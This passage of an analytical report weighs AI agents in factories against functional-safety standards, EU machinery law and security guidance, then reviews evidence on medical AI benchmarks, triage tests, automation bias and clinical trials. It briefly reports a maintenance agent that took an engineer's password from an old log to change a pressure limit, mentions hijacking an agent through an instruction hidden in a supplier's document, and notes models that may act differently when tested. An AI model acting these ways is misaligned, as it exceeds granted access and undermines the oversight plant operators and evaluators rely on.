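A new edition of IEC 61508 would add these classes to the main standard, whose current edition dates from 2010. The draft scope in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* covers class I software, and class II if it also meets the requirements of a new specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. It doesn't cover class III software, although engineers could still use the safety integrity levels for the hardware that runs it. Neither document gives a factory a way to put a frontier model in charge of a safety function. Voting on the new edition had closed by 13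 November 2026, according to Genorma's *IEC 61508-1 ED3* (2026), and the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The part of ISO/IEC TS 22440 with worked examples was still a committee draft in April 2026, according to ISS's *ISO/IEC CD TS 22440-3*.

A factory can still use the maintenance agent if the model only advises or plans and if a simpler system that engineers have verified separately limits the actions that follow.

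| What the agent asks for | What limits it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A higher pump speed | The motor's controller refuses speeds outside a fixed range | The speed is within the range but wrong for today's liquid |
| A higher pressure | The separate sensor and controller cut the power at ten bar | Repeated shutdowns |
| A robot arm to change a filter | A force limit, and a fence that stops the arm when somebody opens it | The arm fits the wrong filter |
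| Wider permissions | Access software with a fixed list of actions; safety settings that staff can change only with a key at the machine | Several permitted actions are dangerous together |

The key would have stopped the agent that found an engineer's password in an old log entry and used it to change a pressure limit. The agent could still have entered the ordinary control system with the password, but it could not have turned a key on the factory floor. Speed is another reason for the separation, because a pressure controller may have to react in a fraction of a second, while a request to a frontier model over a network can take several seconds.

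Separation is harder to achieve than the table suggests, because an agent can make a safety function work more often than its designers expected. Suppose the engineers assumed that the pressure would reach ten bar once in ten years, and that the shutdown would fail on one occasion in a hundred. They would expect a burst pipe about once in 1,000 years:

1/10 per year × 1/100 = 1/1,000 per year.

If the agent runs the pump harder and the pressure reaches ten bar every year, the expected rate rises to one burst in 100 years. The safety function is unchanged and as reliable as before, but a burst is ten times as likely. The Bureau of Indian Standards text puts this kind of indirect effect in a different category from full separation, and offers no adequate method for handling it with class III technology. The factory therefore needs to limit the agent to pressures well below ten bar and count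 how often the shutdown operates.

### Dangers that the limits miss

The agent may give wrong maintenance advice. If it dismisses signs of a worn bearing as noise, the pump may seize or leak hot liquid while the pressure stays normal, so the ten-bar shutdown won't trigger. Too many warnings can be just as harmful. If two of a factory's 200 pumps will fail this month, and the agent flags both along with 5% of the healthy ones, technicians will get about twelve warnings, ten of them false. They may soon stop hurrying to check. A separate vibration alarm or regular inspections give some protection, as long as the factory doesn't cut them to pay for the agent.

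**Unsafe designs.** An agent might help design the pipe or write the program for the safety controller. If it makes the pipe wall so thin that the pipe bursts at eight bar, the shutdown at ten bar comes too late. Independent checks matter more if agents design whole products, as Snabe wants. An engineer can calculate a pipe's strength without knowing how the model designed it, but she has to be given time to do the calculation.

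An AI agent with access to several systems can cause harm even when each machine stays within its limits. Suppose an agent that can book technicians and change pump speeds books a technician to open a pump at nine, moves the job to the afternoon because a part is late, and restarts the pump. If she has not seen the change and already has her hands in the machine, she could be hurt even though every speed and pressure is within its limits. A padlock on the pump's power switch, which many factories already require during repairs, would protect her. An agent could also slow forty cooling pumps at once to reduce wear on their bearings, keeping each pump at an acceptable speed but causing the plant to overheat. Engineers can find such combinations in a hazard analysis, but only if they analyse together all the systems the agent can access, instead of one machine at a time.

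### What the law asks of machine makers

From January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive. According to IoT M2M Council's *EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes*, it covers both complete machines and software sold as a safety component. Safety components with "self-evolving" behaviour based on machine learning need an outside assessment. It is less clear whether "self-evolving" describes a model trained in advance by its developer that doesn't change in use, so a maker who uses one should get an answer from a notified body early.

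Machines were also due to come under the AI Act's high-risk duties, but under the final text of the Digital Omnibus, only a few of the Act's provisions apply directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation. These will cover AI that is a safety component or is itself a machine, and that would have counted as high-risk under the AI Act. They must reflect the Act's high-risk duties, including those on quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. The Commission must have them in force by 2 August 2028, when the postponed high-risk duties begin for other regulated products, including medical devices.

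Manufacturers wanted this because it spares them a second procedure. In principle they will not need a separate assessment under the AI Act, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) puts the saving for a typical small or medium-sized manufacturer at up to €600,000 in the first year. DIGITALEUROPE is a trade association that campaigned for simpler rules, and its figure is a maximum, but two assessments of one machine would certainly have cost more than one. The association also complained that makers of medical devices, most of them small firms, still face both the AI Act and medical device law.

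How much protection remains depends on what the Commission writes. The Omnibus requires a level of protection consistent with the AI Act, and Parliament or the member states can block the Commission's text. But manufacturers may be selling machines under the new regulation for about a year and a half before its AI requirements apply. During that time they can follow standards written for the AI Act, once these exist, and authorities will presume that their machines meet the corresponding machinery requirements. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advised manufacturers not to wait for those standards. They must assess the risks anyway, using current technical standards, and should consider the latest science and technology to avoid liability.

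If the software firm sells the maintenance agent for planning repairs and ordering bearings, the agent is probably not a safety component, so the new AI requirements would not apply to it. Existing law would still cover the pump and the staff. If the firm advertised that the agent prevents dangerous pressure, it would be selling a safety component and would have to prove the claim. As with the hospital's inbox tool, much depends on the declared purpose, but a factory has less reason to worry about this if the pressure shutdown works without the agent.

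Infrastructure can fall under different rules. The AI Act lists safety components used to supply water, gas, heating and electricity as high-risk. Moving machinery out of the Act's direct scope doesn't take these components off that list. The same agent and pump could therefore be subject to different requirements in a waterworks than in a bottling plant.

### Advice for plant operators

Machinery law is aimed mainly at manufacturers. Nine security agencies from seven countries, including the US, Australia, the UK and Germany, have published guidance for the people who run plants, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the American cybersecurity agency, CISA. Operational technology means computer systems that monitor or control physical equipment, from pumps to power grids. The guidance is voluntary and written for critical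 infrastructure, but most of it would suit an ordinary factory.

The agencies' plainest advice is that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. They cite the models' unreliability, including their tendency to invent plausible information. The agencies use a common scheme for industrial networks that runs from sensors and motors at level 0 to a company's business systems at levels 4 and 5. Smaller predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3, close to the machines. Language models belong at levels 4 and 5, where they can work on data copied out of the plant.

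The agencies prefer the plant to send readings out to the AI agent, and they don't want the agent to have a permanent connection back in. With this setup, an attacker who takes over the agent, for example by hiding an instruction in a supplier's document, can give the plant bad advice but can't control its pumps directly. The operator can log everything the agent does under the agent's own identity, so that investigators can tell its actions from an engineer's.

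Under these principles, the maintenance agent would read exported data and propose a work order, and a technician would approve any change to a pump. The agencies don't forbid AI from controlling equipment, but they want operators to limit active control without a person involved, because problems can grow before anyone notices. They also want every process that uses AI to be able to fall back on conventional automation or manual control. Technicians must therefore still know how to run the plant by hand, and the agencies warn that staff may lose those skills if they rely on AI too much.

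Buyers should ask suppliers where the model runs, whether it works without a constant internet connection, and whether the operator can switch the AI features off. The agencies also want suppliers to tell customers when they discover that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. A large utility can put all this in a contract, but a factory with thirty employees will probably have to accept the supplier's standard terms. The smaller buyer therefore has good reason to choose an agent with limited abilities.

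This cautious arrangement gives up some of the speed that makes agents attractive, and it is far from the autonomous production that Snabe wants by 2030. His supporters could fairly ask for evidence that the caution is worth the lost speed. The agencies describe a generator whose operator wants AI to predict failures 30 days ahead and cut downtime by 25%, but this example is fictional. It shows how to set up a trial, with targets and safety requirements agreed beforehand, but provides no results. A factory also can't use the incidents in the 2026 hacking tests to estimate how often a maintenance agent would exceed its limits.

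### Why a hospital cannot copy the factory

A factory can often put a physical barrier between a bad decision and a person. A fence around a robot arm protects workers whether the arm's instructions came from an engineer, a frontier model or a thief. The hospital's message assistant can cause harm through its answer alone. If it ranks the message about the swollen calf as routine, no sensor will detect the mistake and trigger a safety device. A second system could catch the mistake reliably only if it interpreted the message as well as the first, and it would then be just as hard to verify.

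Factories also tend to have a safe state. When the pressure gets too high, the controller stops the pump, and the company loses some production. A hospital can switch off its assistant, but the patients are still ill and their messages keep arriving, so the nurse goes back to reading the messages in order. This difference justifies asking for more direct evidence about a clinical model's answers than about the advice of an agent whose actions a separate system limits.

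The contrast has exceptions. Stopping a mine's ventilation fan or a chemical plant's cooling can be as dangerous as letting it run, and advice about a worn bearing is like a clinical answer in that people act on it. Some medical hazards, meanwhile, do allow a barrier. A drug pump can block any dose above a fixed maximum, no matter which doctor or program orders it. A promise to read every message in the hospital's queue by nine in the evening would be a similar barrier, provided the nurse had time to read them properly and didn't let the assistant's ranking influence her.

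## Do model tests and human supervision make a product safe in use?

A hospital's message queue has no equivalent of the pressure cut-off, so patients depend on how well the model reads their messages and the nurse checks the result. Developers publish a good deal of evidence about the model. If good test results carry over to the ward, somebody could test each model centrally, and most hospitals could skip much of the expensive local vetting that Glenn Cohen described. If the results change with the patients, the staff or the way the software presents an answer, central tests can still screen out bad models, but hospitals will have to do most of the vetting themselves.

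People who trust model tests say that a nurse will catch the few remaining errors, and people who distrust the tests often ask for more human oversight, which the AI Act will require for high-risk systems. Both groups assume that people are good at spotting a machine's mistakes, but this assumption has not held up well when researchers have tested it.

### How HealthBench marks an answer

Language models now get nearly full marks in medical licensing exams, so the exams are no longer much help in judging which model gives better advice. OpenAI's HealthBench is closer to practice. It consists of 5,000 conversations about health, and 262 physicians from 60 countries contributed to it over a year, according to *TheraAgent* (2026). Physicians wrote a rubric for each conversation, listing what a good answer should contain or avoid. The rubrics contain about 48,000 criteria, covering accuracy,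 completeness, communication, understanding of context and following instructions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. Another language model, GPT-4.1, reads each answer and decides which criteria the answer meets.

The score for an answer is the points it earns divided by the most it could have earned. Suppose the conversation is the message about the physiotherapy appointment and the swollen calf, and the rubric gives:

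- 10 points for telling the patient to have the leg examined that day
- 5 for asking whether she is short of breath
- 3 for explaining how to move the appointment
- 2 for plain language

A friendly answer that does everything except send her to be examined scores 10 out of 20 (50%), while a blunt one that says only "have that leg examined today" scores 12 (60%). The scores are close, although the first answer could leave her at home with a blood clot. HealthBench can also deduct points for harmful statements, which helps, but an average over 5,000 conversations still mixes failures like this with missing pleasantries.

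Average scores also hide unreliability, which matters because a patient gets a single answer and it may be a bad one. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey of the field, notes that leading models doubled their average scores within a year, but their worst-case scores were about a third lower than their averages. The models were still unreliable at recognising emergencies and asking for missing information.

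OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's automatic marking with physicians' marking and found that the model agreed with physicians about as often as they agreed with each other. That is a reasonable standard for a marker, but it also means that some of the score reflects questions on which doctors disagree.

The newest results come from HealthBench Professional, a harder test based on clinicians' work. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives these scores from its launch:

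| Who or what answered | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 inside the product ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians, with unlimited time and web access | 43.7 |

OpenAI deliberately chose many conversations that were difficult for its recent models, so a score of 59 doesn't mean that the product gets 41% of clinicians' questions wrong. The gap between the first two rows is more relevant to the dispute, because it shows that the same model scored 11 points higher inside one product than alone. A result for the model is therefore at best a rough guide to the products that software firms build on it. A firm that gives the model worse instructions could presumably lose as many points as OpenAI gained.

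In June, OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reported a similar comparison for GPT-5.5 Instant, the model the company then offered to free users. A panel of physicians rated the model's answers above those of other physicians and found that it missed fewer warning signs. OpenAI also said that the share of health answers in live use with at least one flagged factual problem had fallen by 71% in two months. It did not give the share, and a fall from 10% to 3% would matter far more to patients than one from 0.1% to 0.03%. OpenAI was measuring its own product, and even careful measurements can go wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) records that the company revised Astra's HealthBench values on 22 September, 19 days after publishing them, because it had set up the earlier test incorrectly.

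### The same models with people using them

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested language models with people, who might leave something out or ignore the advice, because benchmark conversations don't include a patient. Their Oxford-led team recruited 1,298 UK adults and asked each to imagine themselves in up to two of ten medical scenarios. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for every scenario, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's.

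Given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group at choosing what to do and worse at naming a relevant condition.

In conversations with people, the models mentioned a relevant condition about 69% of the time, compared with 95% when they worked alone, partly because people had not told them enough. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message gave only partial information. When people were given a list of possible conditions, they often picked the wrong ones. The models' advice was also inconsistent. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed on the brain in very similar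 words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The study's attempt to predict these results is its most useful part for the dispute over central testing. Bean and colleagues first tried exam questions on the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions while its users scored under 20% on the scenario. They then replaced the participants with language models that played patients, a cheap method that developers would like to rely on. The simulated patients did better than the human participants and varied less. Their results predicted the participants' results only weakly for choosing a course of action and not at all for identifying the conditions.

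The study tested GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ and collected its data in the autumn of 2024. Newer models are better at asking for missing details, according to OpenAI, and might lose less information. Participants were also paid £2.25 to imagine having symptoms, and may have tried less hard than someone with real symptoms. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models will score higher on benchmarks, but they think it is unclear whether users will do better too.

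The hospital's message assistant would have less chance than these chatbots did to make up for a poor first message, because it can't ask the patient anything. It receives only what she wrote, which mentions her calf in the last line. But its output is read by a nurse rather than an anxious patient, so the second loss might be smaller.

### The test that found 52%

The claim that a language model underrated 52% of emergencies comes from Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They tested OpenAI's consumer health service between 9 and 11 January 2026, the week it launched, when it ran on gpt-5-mini thinking. They wrote 30 clinical scenarios, each in one version with only symptoms and history and another with findings such as blood results. They tested each of these 60 cases in 16 variants, which produced 960 answers.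 The variants differed in the patient's race and sex, whether a friend or relative had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting to a doctor.

Three physicians independently graded each case on a four-level scale: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Their agreement was high. They settled on one correct level for half the cases and accepted either of two neighbouring levels for the other half.

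Only four of the 60 cases were clear emergencies. They involved either a severe asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of people with diabetes. Each case had 16 variants, which gave 64 answers. In 33 of these (52%), ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Of those 33 answers, 28 were for asthma cases. In one answer, the model identified a sign that the patient was not breathing well enough but concluded that it did not prove immediate respiratory failure.

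ChatGPT Health did much better on four textbook emergencies that the researchers tested separately: stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the main artery. It never underrated their urgency in 128 answers. The patient with the swollen calf might also have been all right, because a suspected clot in a deep vein was one of the cases with two acceptable levels of urgency. Only 3 of the 480 answers on those cases fell below the lowest safe level, though the service usually chose the less urgent of the two acceptable levels.

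Another finding got less attention than the 52% and is harder to explain away. One imaginary patient reported suicidal thoughts. A banner offering a crisis line appeared in all 16 answers when the message contained no test results, but in none when the researchers added normal blood results, which have no bearing on the risk of suicide. A hospital could easily miss a fault like this in a local trial, because finding it would require trying the same message with and without an irrelevant detail.

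OpenAI told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study's design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". The researchers had made the service answer with one of four letters and had not let it ask questions. They listed the single-letter answer as a limitation, because the service might have hedged its advice more in an open conversation. But they thought the written cases made the test conservative, since real users leave out details.

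Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, checked how much the format mattered. They could not get ChatGPT Health in Australia, so they gave the original cases to six other leading models, without the 16 variants. They varied how the patient's message was written and what kind of answer the model had to give. These are the results for the same four emergencies:

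| Patient's message | Form of the answer | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording and test rules | One of four letters, with an explanation | 17% |
| Original wording, test rules removed | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter only | 21% |

Free text produced the worst results, although OpenAI's complaint suggests that a more natural conversation would have produced better ones. Fraile Navarro and colleagues claimed in an earlier version of the retest that natural conversation rescues performance, but they now say that this does not hold in general. However, every free-text answer that counted as too low in the 50% row advised seeing a doctor within a day or two, typically the same day, and many added going to the emergency department if a reading was high or a symptom returned.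 Two of the six models also served as judges and had to turn that advice into a single letter, and they often chose the third level.

Their clinician also disagreed with the original physicians about the asthma patient, who could still speak in full sentences. If she is right, most of the 33 failures were defensible advice. But she was one doctor disagreeing with three, and a patient told to be seen "today" may well wait until the evening. The retest shows that the 52% depends heavily on format, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT Health was safe, since it tested other models.

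### From 104 in 200 to a real rate

If a service rated 52% of emergencies too low, it would underrate 104 of 200 patients with emergencies. This figure is almost useless for predicting errors among real patients, because it assumes that their emergencies resemble those in the test. If all 200 had the asthma attack, the test results (28 of 32 rated too low) would imply 175 errors. If they all had ketoacidosis (5 of 32), there would be about 31, and if they all had the textbook emergencies, there would be none. Adding the textbook cases to the original four lowers the rate to 33 of 192, or 17%, without any change in the software.

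The number of answers also makes the results look more precise than they are. Sixteen variants of one asthma attack test how consistently the service handles that attack, but they can't replace tests on sixteen patients with different illnesses. And a wrong rating harms someone only if she follows it and would otherwise have gone to hospital sooner.

Tests of other models and cases give a wide spread of results:

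- **Respiratory questions:** in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 underrated 4 of 50 high-risk answers, Gemini 3.5 Flash 8 and Grok 4.1 11.
- **Urology:** six models chose the right level 89% of the time in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*. Half the cases were emergencies, so a program that sent everyone to hospital would have scored 50%.
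- **British self-triage:** in *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, ChatGPT and Gemini sent all five written emergencies to hospital, while the NHS 111 online symptom checker missed one and suggested a call with a nurse.
- **Japanese symptom descriptions:** *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* found that a general-purpose model repeatedly failed to turn warning signs into urgent advice.

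The newer models seem to do better, but nobody can rank them from these results because the cases differ as much as the models. Evidence from actual users is scarcer. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review that includes such studies, found that 2% to 17% of assessments underrated urgency, and no study reported a serious adverse event attributable to the AI. That is more reassuring than the 52%, but the studies defined underrating differently, and one dates from the COVID-19 surge, so the tools were not today's frontier models. In that study, 53% of patients the tool classed as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours. Either the tool was too cautious or the patients ignored it, and tests on written cases can't show which.

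Models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. OpenAI lists this possibility among the limits of its own tests of Astra's alignment.

### What reviewers catch

A hospital's assistant never decides alone if a nurse reads its ranking and can overrule it. This would be a strong safeguard if a person and a program together did better than either alone. Bean and colleagues cite two studies in which they did not. Radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and doctors with a language model diagnosed only slightly better than doctors without one. In both studies, the AI alone did better than the doctors using it.

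Safety depends more on what clinicians do when the AI is wrong. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 457 American hospital clinicians to see an AI's predictions with or without an explanation, in written cases of patients struggling to breathe. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were right 73% of the time. A normal AI model raised this by about 3 percentage points, while a model the researchers had deliberately biased lowered it by about 11. Explanations that showed which part of an X-ray the biased model had relied on did not significantly reduce this drop, even when the highlighted area had nothing to do with the illness.

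Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily, and experience only partly protects against it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess mammograms alongside suggestions presented as coming from an AI. Very experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

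Training may not solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI. One group could consult sound advice from a language model. The other group could consult advice with deliberate errors in half the cases, and scored about 14 points lower on diagnosis. This was a small preprint study, but the doctors were free to ignore the model and knew more about its weaknesses than most hospital staff will.

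In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) asked 20 American primary care doctors to review AI-written replies to patients in a simulation. The doctors sent between 35% and 45% of the drafts that contained planted errors without editing them.

To see what this means for a hospital, suppose its AI drafts 200 replies to patients a day, 1% of them contain a serious error, and reviewers catch 60% of those errors. The number that gets through is

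200 × 0.01 × (1 − 0.60) = 0.8 a day,

or about 290 a year. The numbers are invented, but the formula shows why a better model may disappoint. If a new version halves the error rate to 0.5%, the hospital would expect 0.4 uncaught errors a day. But suppose the staff notice how good the drafts have become and read them less carefully, so that they catch only 20% of the errors. The result is again 0.8 a day. The developer's tests would correctly show a safer model, and the patients would be no safer.

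It is not known whether staff would relax that much. The nurse in this example would find it harder to stay alert than the participants in the experiments, because she would read 99 sound drafts for each bad one, while a large share of the advice they saw was wrong. But she would also know the hospital's patients and could telephone them, which no participant could do. A hospital can replace the invented 60% with a real figure by adding a few drafts with known errors to the review queue, as long as it makes sure none reaches a patient.

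### Colonoscopy without the AI

Supervision also requires that people keep the skills to notice mistakes. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for a loss of skill at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to mark possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies. It compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before its introduction with those they performed without AI in the three months after.

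The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients beforehand and 22.4% afterwards. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so they had already learned to work without the software.

The study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI. The patients may have differed between the two periods in ways the researchers did not measure, or the clinics may have been busier in the second. Three months also seems a short time to lose a skill built up over years. The doctors may instead have paid less attention on days without the AI because they had got used to its help, which would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill. A randomised trial could distinguish these explanations, for example by having some doctors work regularly without the AI and testing everyone unaided at the end.

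Even so, a hospital should take the result seriously when planning for times when its assistant is unavailable. A nurse who has read AI summaries for a year may be slower to notice the last line of a patient's message. The security agencies advise plant operators to keep practising manual control, and the same advice applies to nurses.

### Designs that help the reviewer

Asking the nurse to be more careful is easy but unlikely to work for long. Changing when she sees the AI's answer, or which answers she has to read, may help more.

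**An independent first judgement** requires the clinician to record her own view before the AI's answer appears. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?* Those who recorded their view first took no longer over the task, but they agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. The design therefore protects against bad advice but also leads clinicians to reject some good advice. It suits decisions in which a wrong suggestion would do great harm, but not the evening queue, because a nurse who has to judge every message first no longer needs the ranking.

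Selective review concentrates human attention on the cases that most need it. In the Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening, which Lång, Josefsson and colleagues first reported in 2023, a radiologist read every mammogram, and an AI risk score determined which ones a second radiologist also read. This reduced the reading workload by 44% without lowering the number of cancers found.

Suppose the hospital flags 40 of its 200 drafts for careful reading and sends the rest unread, and careful readers catch 90% of the serious errors in the drafts they read. If the flagged drafts contain 80% of the two serious errors a day, readers catch 1.44 and 0.56 get through, fewer than the earlier 0.8. If the flagged drafts contain only half the errors, 1.1 get through, and patients would be safer if a tired nurse read every draft. The method therefore depends on how well the flagging works, which the hospital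 can measure only by checking a random sample of unflagged drafts.

In an automated second check, a separate program examines a person's finished work and interrupts only when something looks wrong. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of this method in 15 Nairobi clinics. Clinicians made their own notes and decisions, and a language model warned them about possible mistakes. Independent physicians who reviewed a sample of visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors among clinicians with the system than among those without it. Patients did not report significantly better recoveries, and OpenAI took part in the study. This is still better evidence than most in the field, because the errors occurred in real consultations.

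The order of work probably helped, since the clinicians had already thought about the patient when the warning came. The situation is different when a second program checks an AI's drafts. If the program catches half of the 0.8 errors a day that the nurse misses, 0.4 a day remain. If it runs on the same model that wrote the drafts, it may overlook the same kinds of error and catch hardly any. It will also raise false alarms, and the nurse may start to ignore them, as the factory's technicians might if they got too many pump warnings.

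### A trial that could settle it

The evidence so far favours local testing, at least for products whose safety depends on how people use them. Exam scores and simulated patients did not predict what the Oxford participants did, and the same model's scores differed by 11 points between two set-ups. But the Oxford study used old models and members of the public. Nobody has shown that results for nurses using a well-designed assistant would differ greatly from one hospital to the next. If the results are similar, there is little reason to repeat the tests in 200 hospitals.

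To find out, researchers would have to try a product in routine use. They could randomly choose ten of twenty hospitals to introduce the assistant first, and compare them with the other ten, where staff would still read messages in the order they arrive. Alternating evenings within one hospital would be cheaper, but habits a nurse forms while using the assistant might affect how she reads messages without it, as may have happened in the Polish clinics. The trial report should name the model version and include the firm's instructions, because without these details nobody can compare the result with test scores. If the developer replaces the model during the trial, the researchers should analyse the two versions separately.

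The most important outcomes are how long people who turn out to have a clot or an infection wait before a clinician examines them, and how many end up in intensive care. Such cases are rare, so even twenty hospitals might need a year or more to see enough of them. Independent error review would produce results sooner. Clinicians would judge a random sample of the messages the assistant had ranked as routine, without knowing how it had ranked them. By the rule of three, if they found no serious error in 3,000 messages, the researchers could be 95% confident that the error rate was below one in a thousand. At two minutes a message, the review would take 100 hours, which would cost little compared with what Cohen's hospitals pay for vetting.

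One trial would show only whether one version helped. Researchers would need to repeat it with several versions to learn whether central tests can replace local ones. They would check whether versions with better benchmark scores also left fewer sick patients waiting, and whether the reduction was similar in large and small hospitals.

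## What faster deployment gains and what delay costs

Delaying a product harms people only if the product works. Suppose a hospital spends six months checking its message assistant before switching it on. If the assistant would have brought patients with blood clots to a doctor sooner, the delay harms some of them. If it would have changed nothing, the hospital has lost very little and saved six months of licence fees. Advocates of faster adoption tend to assume the benefit, while their opponents often write as if delay did no harm. Settling the argument requires measuring the benefit, which researchers have now done for a few products.

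### Results from the health trials

The most useful studies randomly assigned patients or clinicians to work with AI or without it. The products have little in common.

| Product | Kind of AI | Size | Compared with | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast screening, Sweden | Specialised image model | 105,934 women | Two radiologists reading every mammogram | Cancers missed or arising between screenings: 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI, 1.76 without |
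| Consultation aid, Nairobi, first study | General-purpose model (GPT-4o) | 39,849 visits | Clinicians in the same clinics without the aid | 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors |
| Consultation aid, Nairobi area, later trial | General-purpose model (GPT-4o) | 9,691 patients | Clinicians in the same clinics without the aid | No significant change in treatment failures |
| Note-taking, Los Angeles | Two products, at least one using models such as GPT-4 | 238 doctors | Doctors writing notes as usual | 9.5% less time per note with one product, no significant change with the other |
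| Note-taking, two US states | Generative AI product (Abridge) | 66 practitioners | Practice without the software | About 22 minutes less a day on notes |

MASAI, the Swedish trial, is the largest of these, but it provides no evidence about frontier models. It tested Transpara, software that reads mammograms (Femtech Insider, *ScreenPoint Medical's Breast AI reduced interval cancers by 12% in landmark trial*). The 12% reduction in that headline is also uncertain. The trial was designed to test whether screening with AI was at most 20% worse on this measure. It showed this, but its results are consistent with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*).

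There is firmer evidence that screening with AI caught a larger share of cancers, 80.5% compared with 73.8% without it, with no more false alarms. Screening can find growths that would never have harmed the woman, but this is less of a worry here because the improvement was in invasive cancers. The AI also cut radiologists' reading by 44%, so a country short of radiologists has a good reason to adopt it even if the number of missed cancers stays the same.

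The Nairobi aid, which warns clinicians of possible mistakes during a visit, is closer to what a software firm would build on a frontier model. The independent doctors who judged the visits for Korom and colleagues saw only the written record. Because the aid also prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care. When the clinics telephoned patients, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the aid said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% of the others, a difference that chance could explain.

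*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues) reports a follow-up trial in the same network, run between April and July 2025, that counted treatment failures within 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the aid and 2.0% without it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the aid. A reversal like this can happen when patients are spread unevenly. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the aided group and only 9% of the others, and if its patients were sicker than average, they would have made the aid look worse than it was. Neither difference was statistically significant. The best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more.

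Experts who reviewed a sample of clinicians' notes judged that the clinicians with the aid did make better diagnoses and treatment plans. This may have made little difference to patients because 98% of them avoided treatment failure anyway. Clinicians also ignored much of the advice. Experts judged 92% of a sample of 1,000 serious warnings to be safe and appropriate, or mostly so, but the clinicians followed only a fifth of them in full.

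### Minutes saved on notes

In trials of note-taking software, researchers measured clinicians' time and wellbeing rather than patients' health. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compared two products in Los Angeles, Nabla and Microsoft's DAX. Nabla combines its own speech recognition with general-purpose models such as GPT-4, according to the trial's registry entry, reproduced by Syfrah. Doctors using Nabla cut their average time per note by 41 seconds, from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds, according to 24x7's *Evidence Grows, AI Scribe Accuracy Concerns Remain*. But the reduction relative to the control group was 9.5%, or only about 26 seconds, so some of the saving would probably have happened without the software. Doctors also reported that both products occasionally made clinically significant mistakes.

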